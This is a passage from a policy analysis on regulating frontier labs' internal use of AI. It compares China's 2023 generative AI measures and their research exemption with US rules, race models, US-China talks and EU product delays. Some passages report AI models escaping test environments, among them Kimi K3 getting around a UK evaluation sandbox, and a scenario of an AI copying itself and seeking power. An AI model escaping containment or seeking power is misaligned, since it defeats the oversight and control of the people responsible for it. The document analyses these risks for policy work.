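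Once the chatbot is online, the company must also label the images and videos the chatbot generates. If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop generating that content, correct the model and report the matter. Officials can inspect the service and make the company explain its training data and algorithms. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

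These checks were slow at first. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. But Sun and Zeng report in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that eleven companies had approval by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the measures took effect.

It is harder to say how strictly officials now apply the rules. Sheehan thinks years of meetings with companies have taught regulators enough about the technology to make enforcement quicker and more reasonable. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard for these services, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

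Tests of this kind reveal little about the dangers of internal use. A model could answer every question about subversion correctly and still deceive its developers or break out of a test environment. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to test it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

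### The exemption for research and internal use

Article 2 applies the 2023 measures to services for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" but do not offer it to the public there. Because the exemption includes "use", it covers a lab's own staff using a finished model to write code or run experiments, as well as the work of building one.

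If Moonshot trained a successor to K3 and let its researchers use it for three months to design the next model, the measures would require no assessment, filing or report during that time. If Moonshot then added the model to its public chatbot, it would have to complete all the usual checks, and officials could ask how it had trained the model.

Because Moonshot already serves the public with other models, a strict reader could argue from the wording that the whole company has lost the exemption. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the exemption more broadly, as covering any research, development or application that doesn't serve the domestic public. Their reading fits the opening of Article 2 better. Even on the strict reading, the duties that apply to development mostly concern the source and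 quality of training data, data labelling and discrimination. They wouldn't make a lab wait before using its own model.

Regulators added the explicit exemption after publishing a draft for comment in April 2023. In the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the draft applies to "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and also to public services. On this reading, a lab would have had duties from the start of development. The Chinese sentence is more ambiguous and can also mean that the draft covered only those who developed or used such products to serve the public. The final version may therefore have narrowed the rules or only clarified an existing limit.

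Companies had pressed for changes to the draft. Sun and Zeng list Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the firms whose comments seem to have influenced the final text. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy describes quiet lobbying by Baidu and roundtables where scholars proposed softer wording. Regulators also dropped fines of up to 100,000 yuan (under $15,000) and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content. The draft would have required companies to ensure their training data were accurate and objective, but the final measures require only effective steps to improve the data.

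Duan and colleagues say that exempting research greatly reduces the burden on companies during development. They also expected the exemption to reassure ordinary businesses that wanted to use AI to make their offices more efficient. This suggests that in 2023 the regulators were probably not thinking much about labs that use AI to build AI.

Sun and Zeng point out that the older rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes can apply to AI services sold only to other businesses, not just to services for the public. But these rules still regulate services and deal with what people see online, so a lab's research with its own model probably falls outside them too.

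### Moves towards the development stage

Chinese officials have since begun to pay attention to what happens before release, though mostly in non-binding documents. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a framework on AI safety every September since 2024. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* identified risks at every stage from system design and training to maintenance, and proposed guidelines for developers. The 2025 version added precautions for particular stages, such as a way to restore an earlier version of a model during research and development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025). The 2025 version also described a scenario in which an AI unexpectedly becomes much more intelligent and begins to acquire resources, copy itself and seek power.

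TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development. Research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate itself through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what they can foresee and control. Thorbecke (2026), who has resisted much of the apocalyptic talk about AI, cites this warning in the column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* as a sign that Beijing acknowledges the danger.

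The framework includes safety guidelines for developing models and a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, but none of it is binding on labs. The committee describes its aim as building consensus on good practice and calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the previous version as a "standards roadmap".

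A roadmap like this can gain legal force later. Chinese regulations often leave the details to technical standards, and a company that wants approval for a chatbot has to take those standards seriously. But the regulator's leverage comes from its power to approve public services, and a lab needs no approval to use a model in-house. A standard for in-house use would therefore remain voluntary unless Beijing changed Article 2 or passed another law.

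The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. The agencies want developers to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, and are relevant to labs whose agents run experiments or change code. But the Straits Times describes no penalty for ignoring them and no inspection of agents inside labs, so they are probably much weaker than the 2023 measures.

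A comprehensive AI law could change more. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up work on one. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms covering AI's full life cycle, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). A full life cycle should include training and testing, so the standards could apply to models before release. But Caixin reports no draft or date, and Wang's reported remarks do not commit the government to regulating internal use.

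China's earlier promises of AI legislation give some reason for caution. The country put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, then delayed it in favour of smaller changes to existing rules. In March 2026 the justice minister promised to speed up research into AI legislation, and in August a Foreign Ministry official made a similar promise to the United Nations. In November the planning agency was still promising faster progress. Sun and Zeng note that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model law that doesn't appear to be limited to public services, but the government hasn't adopted it.

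| Measure | Status | Binding on labs? | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Yes | No, Article 2 exempts it |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Probably only as guidance | Possibly, where labs use agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Issued September 2026 | No | Yes, as advice on research and development |
| Full-life-cycle safety standards | Announced November 2026 | Not yet | Possibly |
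| Comprehensive AI law | Announced, without a date | Not yet | Unknown |

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to stop AI from escaping human control, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging Chinese statements compiled by the campaign group MIRI. Other officials worry more about American AI. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that models such as Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. That concern could lead Beijing to speed up its own labs as easily as to restrain them.

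### Control without an AI law

The Chinese state doesn't need an AI law to stop a company. The Carnegie Endowment describes a crackdown on the technology industry between 2020 and 2022. Officials suspended the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State bodies also took board seats in some technology companies. The government could surely tell a lab to switch off a model too, but these cases concerned finance, competition and data security, and none involved a lab's use of an unreleased model.

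The state can also influence labs by investing in them. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, and a 2017 plan directed that system towards AI. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan has since invested in several projects, according to Caixin. A state investor could press a lab to be careful, but these funds are meant to speed up the industry's development.

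On chips, the 2023 measures encourage but do not require companies to adopt "safe and reliable" hardware, a phrase Chinese officials often use for domestic products. According to press reports, officials have gone further, pressing companies to avoid some Nvidia chips and advising leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and the 2023 measures contain neither restriction. If the reports are right, the state limits where some researchers can go and which chips they can use, but this doesn't mean anyone checks what their models do.

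The Carnegie Endowment finds that Chinese officials loosen their control when they think China is behind in technology and tighten it when they feel strong. A Chinese lab that overtook American labs might therefore face stricter control, which would help limit its lead. But this cycle may not repeat. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China has had more confidence in its technology but a weak economy, and these push policy in opposite directions.

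The US government also has informal power. In May 2026 Trump cancelled an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China. On 2 June he signed a lighter version, under which companies can volunteer their most powerful models for government testing 30 days before release, instead of the 90 days in the cancelled order. The Hoover Institution notes that the new order explicitly rules out interpreting it to require a licence or advance clearance.

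Later that month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) reports that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. Goldstein does not say whether the order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. If it did, the government directly restricted internal use, a form of heavy oversight, without any AI statute. Fortune described the export controls on Anthropic's models as temporary, but even a short interruption can hurt a company if it removes part of a research team.

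The press covered Anthropic's dispute with the US government, but a phone call from a Chinese official to a lab might leave no public record. The lack of documented interventions in China is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

### The two countries compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | California and New York require large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send officials summaries | Security assessment for influential public services, but only advice for in-house work |
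| Incident reports | Both states set deadlines for reporting serious incidents | Companies must report illegal content in public services, and general cybersecurity rules might cover a break-in by an in-house model |
| Outside access | Federal testing is voluntary, labs admit evaluators by choice, and Illinois requires third-party evaluation | Officials can inspect public services and labs may commission outside assessments, but nobody has proposed embedded evaluators |
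| Power to stop work | The state laws give officials no power to stop internal use, but the Commerce Department has restricted access to two models | Officials can suspend a public service and have broad informal power over companies |

China is stricter than the United States about releases but less strict about internal use. A Chinese company must satisfy officials before it opens an influential chatbot to the public, while an American company can decline the federal tests. For internal use, large American developers must already give two states regular information that China's 2023 measures don't require labs to give anyone. If a federal law overrode the state laws, most of the difference on internal use would disappear.

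Opponents of oversight can fairly object that China doesn't match even the light American duties, but those duties barely delay research, so the imbalance does American labs little harm. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would put them at a greater disadvantage, because China's published AI rules contain nothing like it. American labs would have to wait while Chinese labs carried on, unless Beijing intervened informally.

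### Does China's record show that regulation is harmless?

Sheehan cites China's history in reply to those who fear that regulation would make America fall behind. For four years, he writes, China had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations, and it largely caught up in that time. He doesn't claim that the regulations caused this. In his view, capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and they have recently helped American companies regain some of their advantage. He also thinks China limited the damage by issuing narrow rules quickly and revising them often.

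China's approval system did not stop its AI industry from growing. The country had nearly 1,000 large language models by October 2026, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that Thorbecke cites. The record also counts against Zuckerberg's warning about delaying American releases "even by a month", because some Chinese companies waited several months for approval and China still narrowed the gap with the United States.

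China's generative AI rules provide much less evidence about regulating internal use than about regulating public services, because Article 2 exempts internal use. While a Chinese lab waits for permission to launch a chatbot, its researchers can already use the model to build the next one. China has published no rule that stops them, so its experience doesn't show what such a rule would do. The exemption, which Sheehan doesn't discuss, may be one reason why such burdensome rules did so little harm.

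Even for releases, nobody can observe how fast China would have caught up without the rules. Some of the companies that abandoned generative AI in 2023 might have built good models. Chinese labs could also make up for lost time by distilling American models, whereas American labs have no leader to copy.

The history of the 2023 measures gives opponents of regulation some support. Beijing softened its draft when the economy was in trouble and ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese AI was. The Carnegie Endowment cites an analysis by the Chinese scholar Zhang Linghan called "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Chinese policymakers evidently believed that stricter rules could hold their companies back, and China caught up under the softened rules.

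Sheehan also wrote before the strictest American proposals appeared. On 3 June 2026, he wrote that the proposals under serious consideration were far less burdensome than China's rules, which was reasonable when the main federal measure was voluntary testing before release. The waiting period and blocking power that Amodei proposed in November would restrict in-house research, which China's 2023 measures do not restrict.

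## Can one country adopt rules first without losing?

China puts no waiting period on its labs' in-house research, so if the United States adopted one, only American labs would have to wait at first. Whether they lost their lead would depend on how big it was, how long they had to wait, and whether Chinese labs skipped precautions to overtake them. Researchers use formal models of technology races to study when a rival would do that.

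### How much safety can a leader afford?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a four-variable model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability, c | A team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and μ |
| Safety, s | The precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
| Enmity, e | How much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1 |
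| μ | How much skill matters compared with cutting corners |

A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. A team with enmity e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

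Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ/e

In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice, the leader's safety is Δ/e, capped at 1.

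For example, suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth slightly less to it than losing, which is worth 0.3. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with safety of almost 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to it and losing only 0.4, so the less careful follower would overtake the leader. With a gap of 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety and still win.

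In this model, one unit of capability equals the lead a team would give up by taking every precaution. If those precautions would take a year, a four-month lead is a gap of one third of a unit. The table shows the level of safety a leader could choose and still stay ahead, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster. The one-year and five-year figures are only illustrations.

| Lead and enmity | Complete safety takes 1 year | Complete safety takes 5 years |
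|---|---|---|
| 4 months, enmity 1 | 33% | 7% |
| 4 months, enmity 0.5 | 67% | 13% |
| 8 months, enmity 1 | 67% | 13% |
| 8 months, enmity 0.5 | 100% | 27% |

Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead corresponds to an enmity of 1, where the leader spends exactly as much time on safety as it has in lead. With less enmity, it can spend longer, because the follower would rather lose to a careful leader than win with a dangerous AI. But how long safety takes matters even more than enmity. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years of slowdown, the second column applies, and the United States is unlikely to have a long enough lead to achieve safety alone.

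The model also gives a reason for national rules that is missing from the China argument. An American lab's closest competitor is often another American lab. Suppose the second American lab is a month behind the leader, a Chinese lab is six months behind, complete safety takes a year, and enmity is 1 among all three. Without a law, the leader can reach a safety level of only 1/12, or about 8 per cent, before it loses its lead. If a law holds both American labs to the same standard, the closest rival that can choose a lower one is the Chinese lab, so the standard can rise to 6/12, or 50 per cent. This may help explain why Amodei wants a law requiring a 60- to 90-day wait but won't impose the wait on Anthropic alone.

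### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. With five teams that all know every team's capability, the risk is 67 per cent. A team cuts its precautions when it finds a rival close behind, which is more likely when there are more teams.

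That could be a problem for oversight, since risk assessments and outside tests generate exactly this kind of information. But the result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

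1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a score lead of 0.3, a state wins 57 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if m is 10. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners improves a state's chances so little that it isn't worth the danger.

Sharing information can therefore lead states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, or to cut corners if they learn they are close. In the paper's plotted example, with enmity of 0.9, sharing information makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. According to the paper, decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. This seems to describe much frontier AI development, in which labs improve known methods and buy more chips, so the worry that sharing information could make the race more dangerous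 can't be dismissed.

But not knowing a rival's capabilities is dangerous too. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles they had, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Governments could make the same mistake about AI models that labs use only internally, because outsiders can't see how good those models are.

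However, governments can oversee labs without telling rivals anything. California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risks are confidential, so officials can learn about a lab's safety without revealing how capable its newest AI system is. A legislator who takes these race models seriously would publish incidents and safety practices but keep capability results private, at least when the race is close.

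A longer lead may not make the race safer either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, describing that work, note that a larger gap between bitter rivals can increase the risk. A follower with little hope of winning safely may gamble on the risky technology.

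### If the assumptions are wrong

Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is one prize, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that safety always reduces speed. All three assumptions are doubtful for in-house AI research.

Companies and countries may compete over many generations of models, as Anthropic expects, rather than for a single prize. Losing one round would then matter less, so a leader could take more precautions. Rivals who compete repeatedly can also reward each other's restraint, which they can't do in a one-time race. A single prize is most plausible if fully automated research lets one lab pull ahead permanently, which Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent.

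The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster makes the race look safer than it is. The models that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 did so before any company had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk, and find that both sides then take fewer precautions. Each side bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. If the two sides contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its capability, each chooses 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless that was already the maximum). A domestic rule can correct this for American labs but not for Chinese ones.

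Safety precautions don't always slow research. Reports and embedded evaluators barely delay it, and a precaution that prevented an accident like the one behind OpenAI's month-long pause could save time. In the model, a precaution that doesn't slow a team raises s without lowering the team's score, so the leader should take it regardless of the gap or what the rival does. Opponents therefore can't use the race models to argue against light oversight that runs alongside research, though the models do support caution about long waits.

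### Domestic harms and shared risks

In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues that the United States should not wait for China before regulating AI. He compares AI regulation to the Clean Air Act. Smoke from American power plants harms Americans, so the Act is worth having if its benefits to them exceed its costs, whatever the air is like in Beijing. AI companies are also already liable for fraud, libel and trespass, and it would be odd to suspend those laws until China had matching ones. Sunstein would build on them with a commission that could also protect property and cybersecurity.

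Climate change is harder because emissions anywhere cause harm everywhere. Sunstein thinks a country should still act first, since it gets some of the benefit itself and may spur others to follow, but that it has to weigh the costs and benefits carefully. He applies the same caution to AI, because a rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks could do great damage if it also held back the AI that defends against them. His commission would therefore have to protect against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests.

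In a comment on the essay, Matt Reardon objected that this misses the dispute, which is over rules strong enough to guard against existential risks. Few people deny that some AI rules are sensible, but these stronger rules restrict the same research that might decide who wins. He also argued that emissions are a matter of degree, whereas AI may have a threshold beyond which one side takes everything or everyone loses.

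Reardon is right about the heavy proposals. Amodei's waiting period is meant to keep people in control of AI that builds AI, but if American and Chinese labs could both lose control, Americans are exposed to both risks. However, much of what goes wrong with internal use, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, is domestic in Sunstein's sense. A duty to report such incidents, or to test containment beforehand, protects the companies that might be hit next, even if no Chinese lab does the same.

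A rule can also be worthwhile against shared risks. Suppose, for illustration, that American labs have a 4 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe and Chinese labs have a 2 per cent chance, for a total of about 6 per cent. A rule that halves the American risk lowers the total to about 4 per cent. It does more harm than good only if it more than doubles the Chinese risk, for instance by giving a Chinese lab a chance to take the lead by dropping its precautions. A quarterly report is very unlikely to do that, but a 90-day wait on every model might if the Chinese lab were close enough behind.

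American caution could help prevent a catastrophe, not merely postpone it, even if a Chinese lab reaches the same dangerous capability a few months later. American labs would have to use the time to learn how to control such models and publish what they find. Chinese labs can copy those methods, as they have copied much else, and would have a reason to, since they don't want to lose control of their models either. This argument depends on a few months being long enough to learn anything that matters, and Amodei and Lifland disagree about that.

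### Four strategies

| Strategy | First step | If China does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone within the lead (Amodei) | Pass domestic rules, including a 60- to 90-day wait | Keep the rules as long as the lead can bear them |
| Prepare and extend the lead (Institute for Progress) | Collect information and build tools, without slowing research yet | Little is lost |
| Pause, then negotiate (AI Futures Project) | Stop AI research and development and seek a deal | Resume, but as slowly as possible without losing |
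| Conditional duties | Pass rules whose strength depends on rivals' conduct | The stronger duties never take effect |

An advantage of Amodei's strategy is that it doesn't need Beijing's agreement. But a 60- to 90-day wait could use up all of a four-month lead, so the agency that set the length of the wait would need a good estimate of the lead, and the available estimates differ by months. Lifland complains that Amodei hardly mentions international coordination and seems to believe that a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small. Amodei does say that he would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely.

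Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose a smaller commitment, made up of "low-regret" measures that would be useful even if the risks prove small. They were replying to an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies, that asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Under their proposal, the government would get more information about automated research, hire people who understand it, and invest in defences against misuse and in technology for verifying what other countries' labs are doing. If pacing became necessary, it would apply only to research activities above carefully set danger thresholds. Companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power from those activities into safety work or practical uses of AI.

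This strategy puts almost none of the American lead at risk, which should appeal to anyone convinced by the China argument. But preparation doesn't slow anything down, and Fist and Khan themselves ask how long policymakers would have to decide if capabilities keep growing exponentially. They also want to extend the US lead, and one reader asked how that fits with turning away from ever more capable models. The goals are compatible if the lead grows because export controls and better security hold rivals back without speeding up American research. If it grows because American labs automate their research faster, the danger arrives sooner. And if *Safety Not Guaranteed* is right about bitter rivals, even a lead gained through export controls could push China to take more risks.

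The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause first. Lifland argues that stopping AI research and development as soon as possible would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and that the two countries should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Under this plan, American labs would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, and the United States would then also try to slow China down.

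A pause sacrifices progress, so it is a more convincing signal than a speech, but it is also very risky. If negotiations took six months and Chinese labs carried on, the United States could lose most of a six-month lead. A halt to internal research is also nearly invisible from outside. Chinese officials could see that American companies had stopped releasing models, but would have to take their word that nobody was using an unreleased model to build the next one. Evaluators inside the labs could confirm the halt, though Beijing might not trust Americans to do so.

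Congress could avoid risking the American lead on China's response by making the rules conditional. For example, it could require a 14-day wait immediately and extend it to 90 days once China imposed something similar. That promise would give Beijing a reason to act, because its labs could slow down knowing that American ones would too. Congress could instead tie the wait to the measured lead and shorten it when Chinese models came close. The lead is easier to check than Chinese conduct, but the precautions would be weakest when the race was closest. Chinese labs would also have a reason to withhold their best models so that they looked further behind than they were.

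*The IAEA Solution* examines a different bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. The United States might offer China medical AI or safety methods in exchange for limits on automated AI research. This would run against the current policy of restricting China's access to technology, and someone would have to verify what Chinese labs did with their in-house models.

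Verification is the main obstacle to any conditional arrangement on internal use. Inspectors can count missiles and anyone can notice a new chatbot, but checking whether a lab waited ten days or ninety before letting a finished model write code for its successor requires access to the lab's records. No government has offered a rival that access, and until one does, a conditional duty is likely to stay at its lower setting. That setting could still include reports and evaluators, which take so little time that making them conditional on what China does would gain nothing.

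### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI, but had announced no limits on their labs. When officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this the first substantive joint statement by the two countries' leaders on AI's national security risks.

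The main agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, officials preparing for the visit in New York had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wanted them to discuss slowing down as well.

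ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments published on the outcome. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two things but called the subject AI, a small difference because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or requires anything of a lab.

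Four days after Xi left, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six American companies. The accord is unrelated to the dialogue, and China is not a party to it. That week Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), so it was unclear how much he wanted from the talks he had just agreed to.

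The United States seemed more willing to cooperate in November. On the 11th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the two countries would set up a channel for notifying each other of risks and compare standards for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). This suggests that the channel agreed in September was not yet working. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not define it. Earlier that week, the United States had also sought to extend its lead by tightening its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

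China is also setting up its own forum. On 6 November its legislature ratified an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Writing in Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to internal use, but a duty limited to models awaiting release would not cover models a lab never meant to release.

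For now, the incident channel is the most practical result. If an American lab's model escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick call could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for a US government operation. But officials can pass on only what they know, and a lab may have up to 15 days to tell California about a serious incident. China's AI rules don't clearly require a lab to report an escape by an in-house model. The channel would be more useful if labs had to report such incidents quickly to their national government, and either country could require this without waiting for the other.

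## Have AI companies answered regulation by withholding products or by moving development?

Opponents of oversight also predict that companies would move their research to places with laxer rules. The best-known evidence for this is a series of AI products that reached Europeans late or not at all. These are cases of geofencing, which means withholding a product or feature from users in a particular territory, but a company can do that without moving its research.

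Since 2023, AI companies have repeatedly delayed products or restricted them by region, and OpenAI has more than once raised the possibility of leaving a jurisdiction. There is no documented case of a frontier developer moving its research to escape an AI law.

### Products that reached Europe late

In the first case, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, according to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023). It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal information while it investigated a possible data breach, Fortune (2023) reported. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out conditions for lifting the block, which included keeping out children under 13 and running a public information campaign about the use of personal data in training. OpenAI published more about how it collects and uses training data, among other changes,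 and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

Google withheld its chatbot Bard from the EU for longer. Brinkmann's *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again* (2023) reports that Google launched Bard in March 2023 and soon offered it in 180 countries, none of them in the EU. In June, Google told its main EU privacy regulator, the Irish Data Protection Commission, that it would launch there within days. The regulator had seen no data protection impact assessment and had received no detailed briefing, Silicon Republic reported, and Google postponed the launch. Bard reached the EU on 13 July with clearer information for users and more control over their data, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). An impact assessment is normally a light duty, but Google lost about a month because it had to satisfy the regulator before launch.

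Meta gave a vaguer reason in July 2024, when it announced that it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images, video and audio as well as text, in the EU. It cited the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). European companies could not use the models either, even though Meta was releasing them under an open licence. Meta still planned to release them in Britain, which has similar data protection law, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta's AI assistant was also unavailable in the EU at the time, and according to heise online's *Meta*, it was unclear which EU law was responsible. Meta launched the assistant there in March 2025 as a text-only chatbot. Llama 4 came out a month later, and its licence still excluded companies based in the EU from its multimodal models.

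In June 2024, Apple withheld Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and two features for sharing or mirroring a screen in the EU. It cited the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals access on equal terms. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, replied that Apple had openly admitted to "another way of disabling competition", according to Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*. European iPhones got Apple Intelligence in April 2025, about six months after American ones.

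In 2025 Apple also held back a live translation feature for its AirPods earphones in the EU. iDrop News' *Apple Confirms EU Digital Markets Act Is Blocking New iPhone Features* explains that releasing it there would probably have required Apple to open it to makers of competing earphones. That September Apple asked the EU to repeal the DMA, and the European Commission refused, according to AP (2025). The feature reached the EU in December.

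The longest-running dispute of 2026 concerns Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant. In June Apple announced that EU users would get it on Macs and watches but not on iPhones or iPads. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) attributes the difference to the Digital Markets Act, which treats the iPhone's operating system, but not the Mac's, as a gatekeeper platform. Apple objected that it would have to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and act inside other apps. It had designed an intermediary system to make this safer and wanted 18 months to introduce it. The Commission called that a request for an exemption and said the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only", as quoted in ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

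Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, held a video call with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Siri AI was still missing from EU iPhones in early November.

| Product withheld | Law cited | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection | 4 weeks in 2023 | Returned with privacy changes |
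| Google Bard in the EU | Data protection | About 4 months in 2023 | Launched with more user controls |
| Meta AI assistant in the EU | Unclear | Until March 2025 | Launched as a text-only chatbot |
| Multimodal Llama models in the EU | Unclear | From 2024 | Still excluded in Llama 4's licence of April 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on EU iPhones | DMA | About 6 months, 2024–25 | Launched |
| AirPods live translation in the EU | DMA | About 3 months in 2025 | Launched |
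| Siri AI on EU iPhones and iPads | DMA | Since its announcement in June 2026 | Unresolved in November 2026 |

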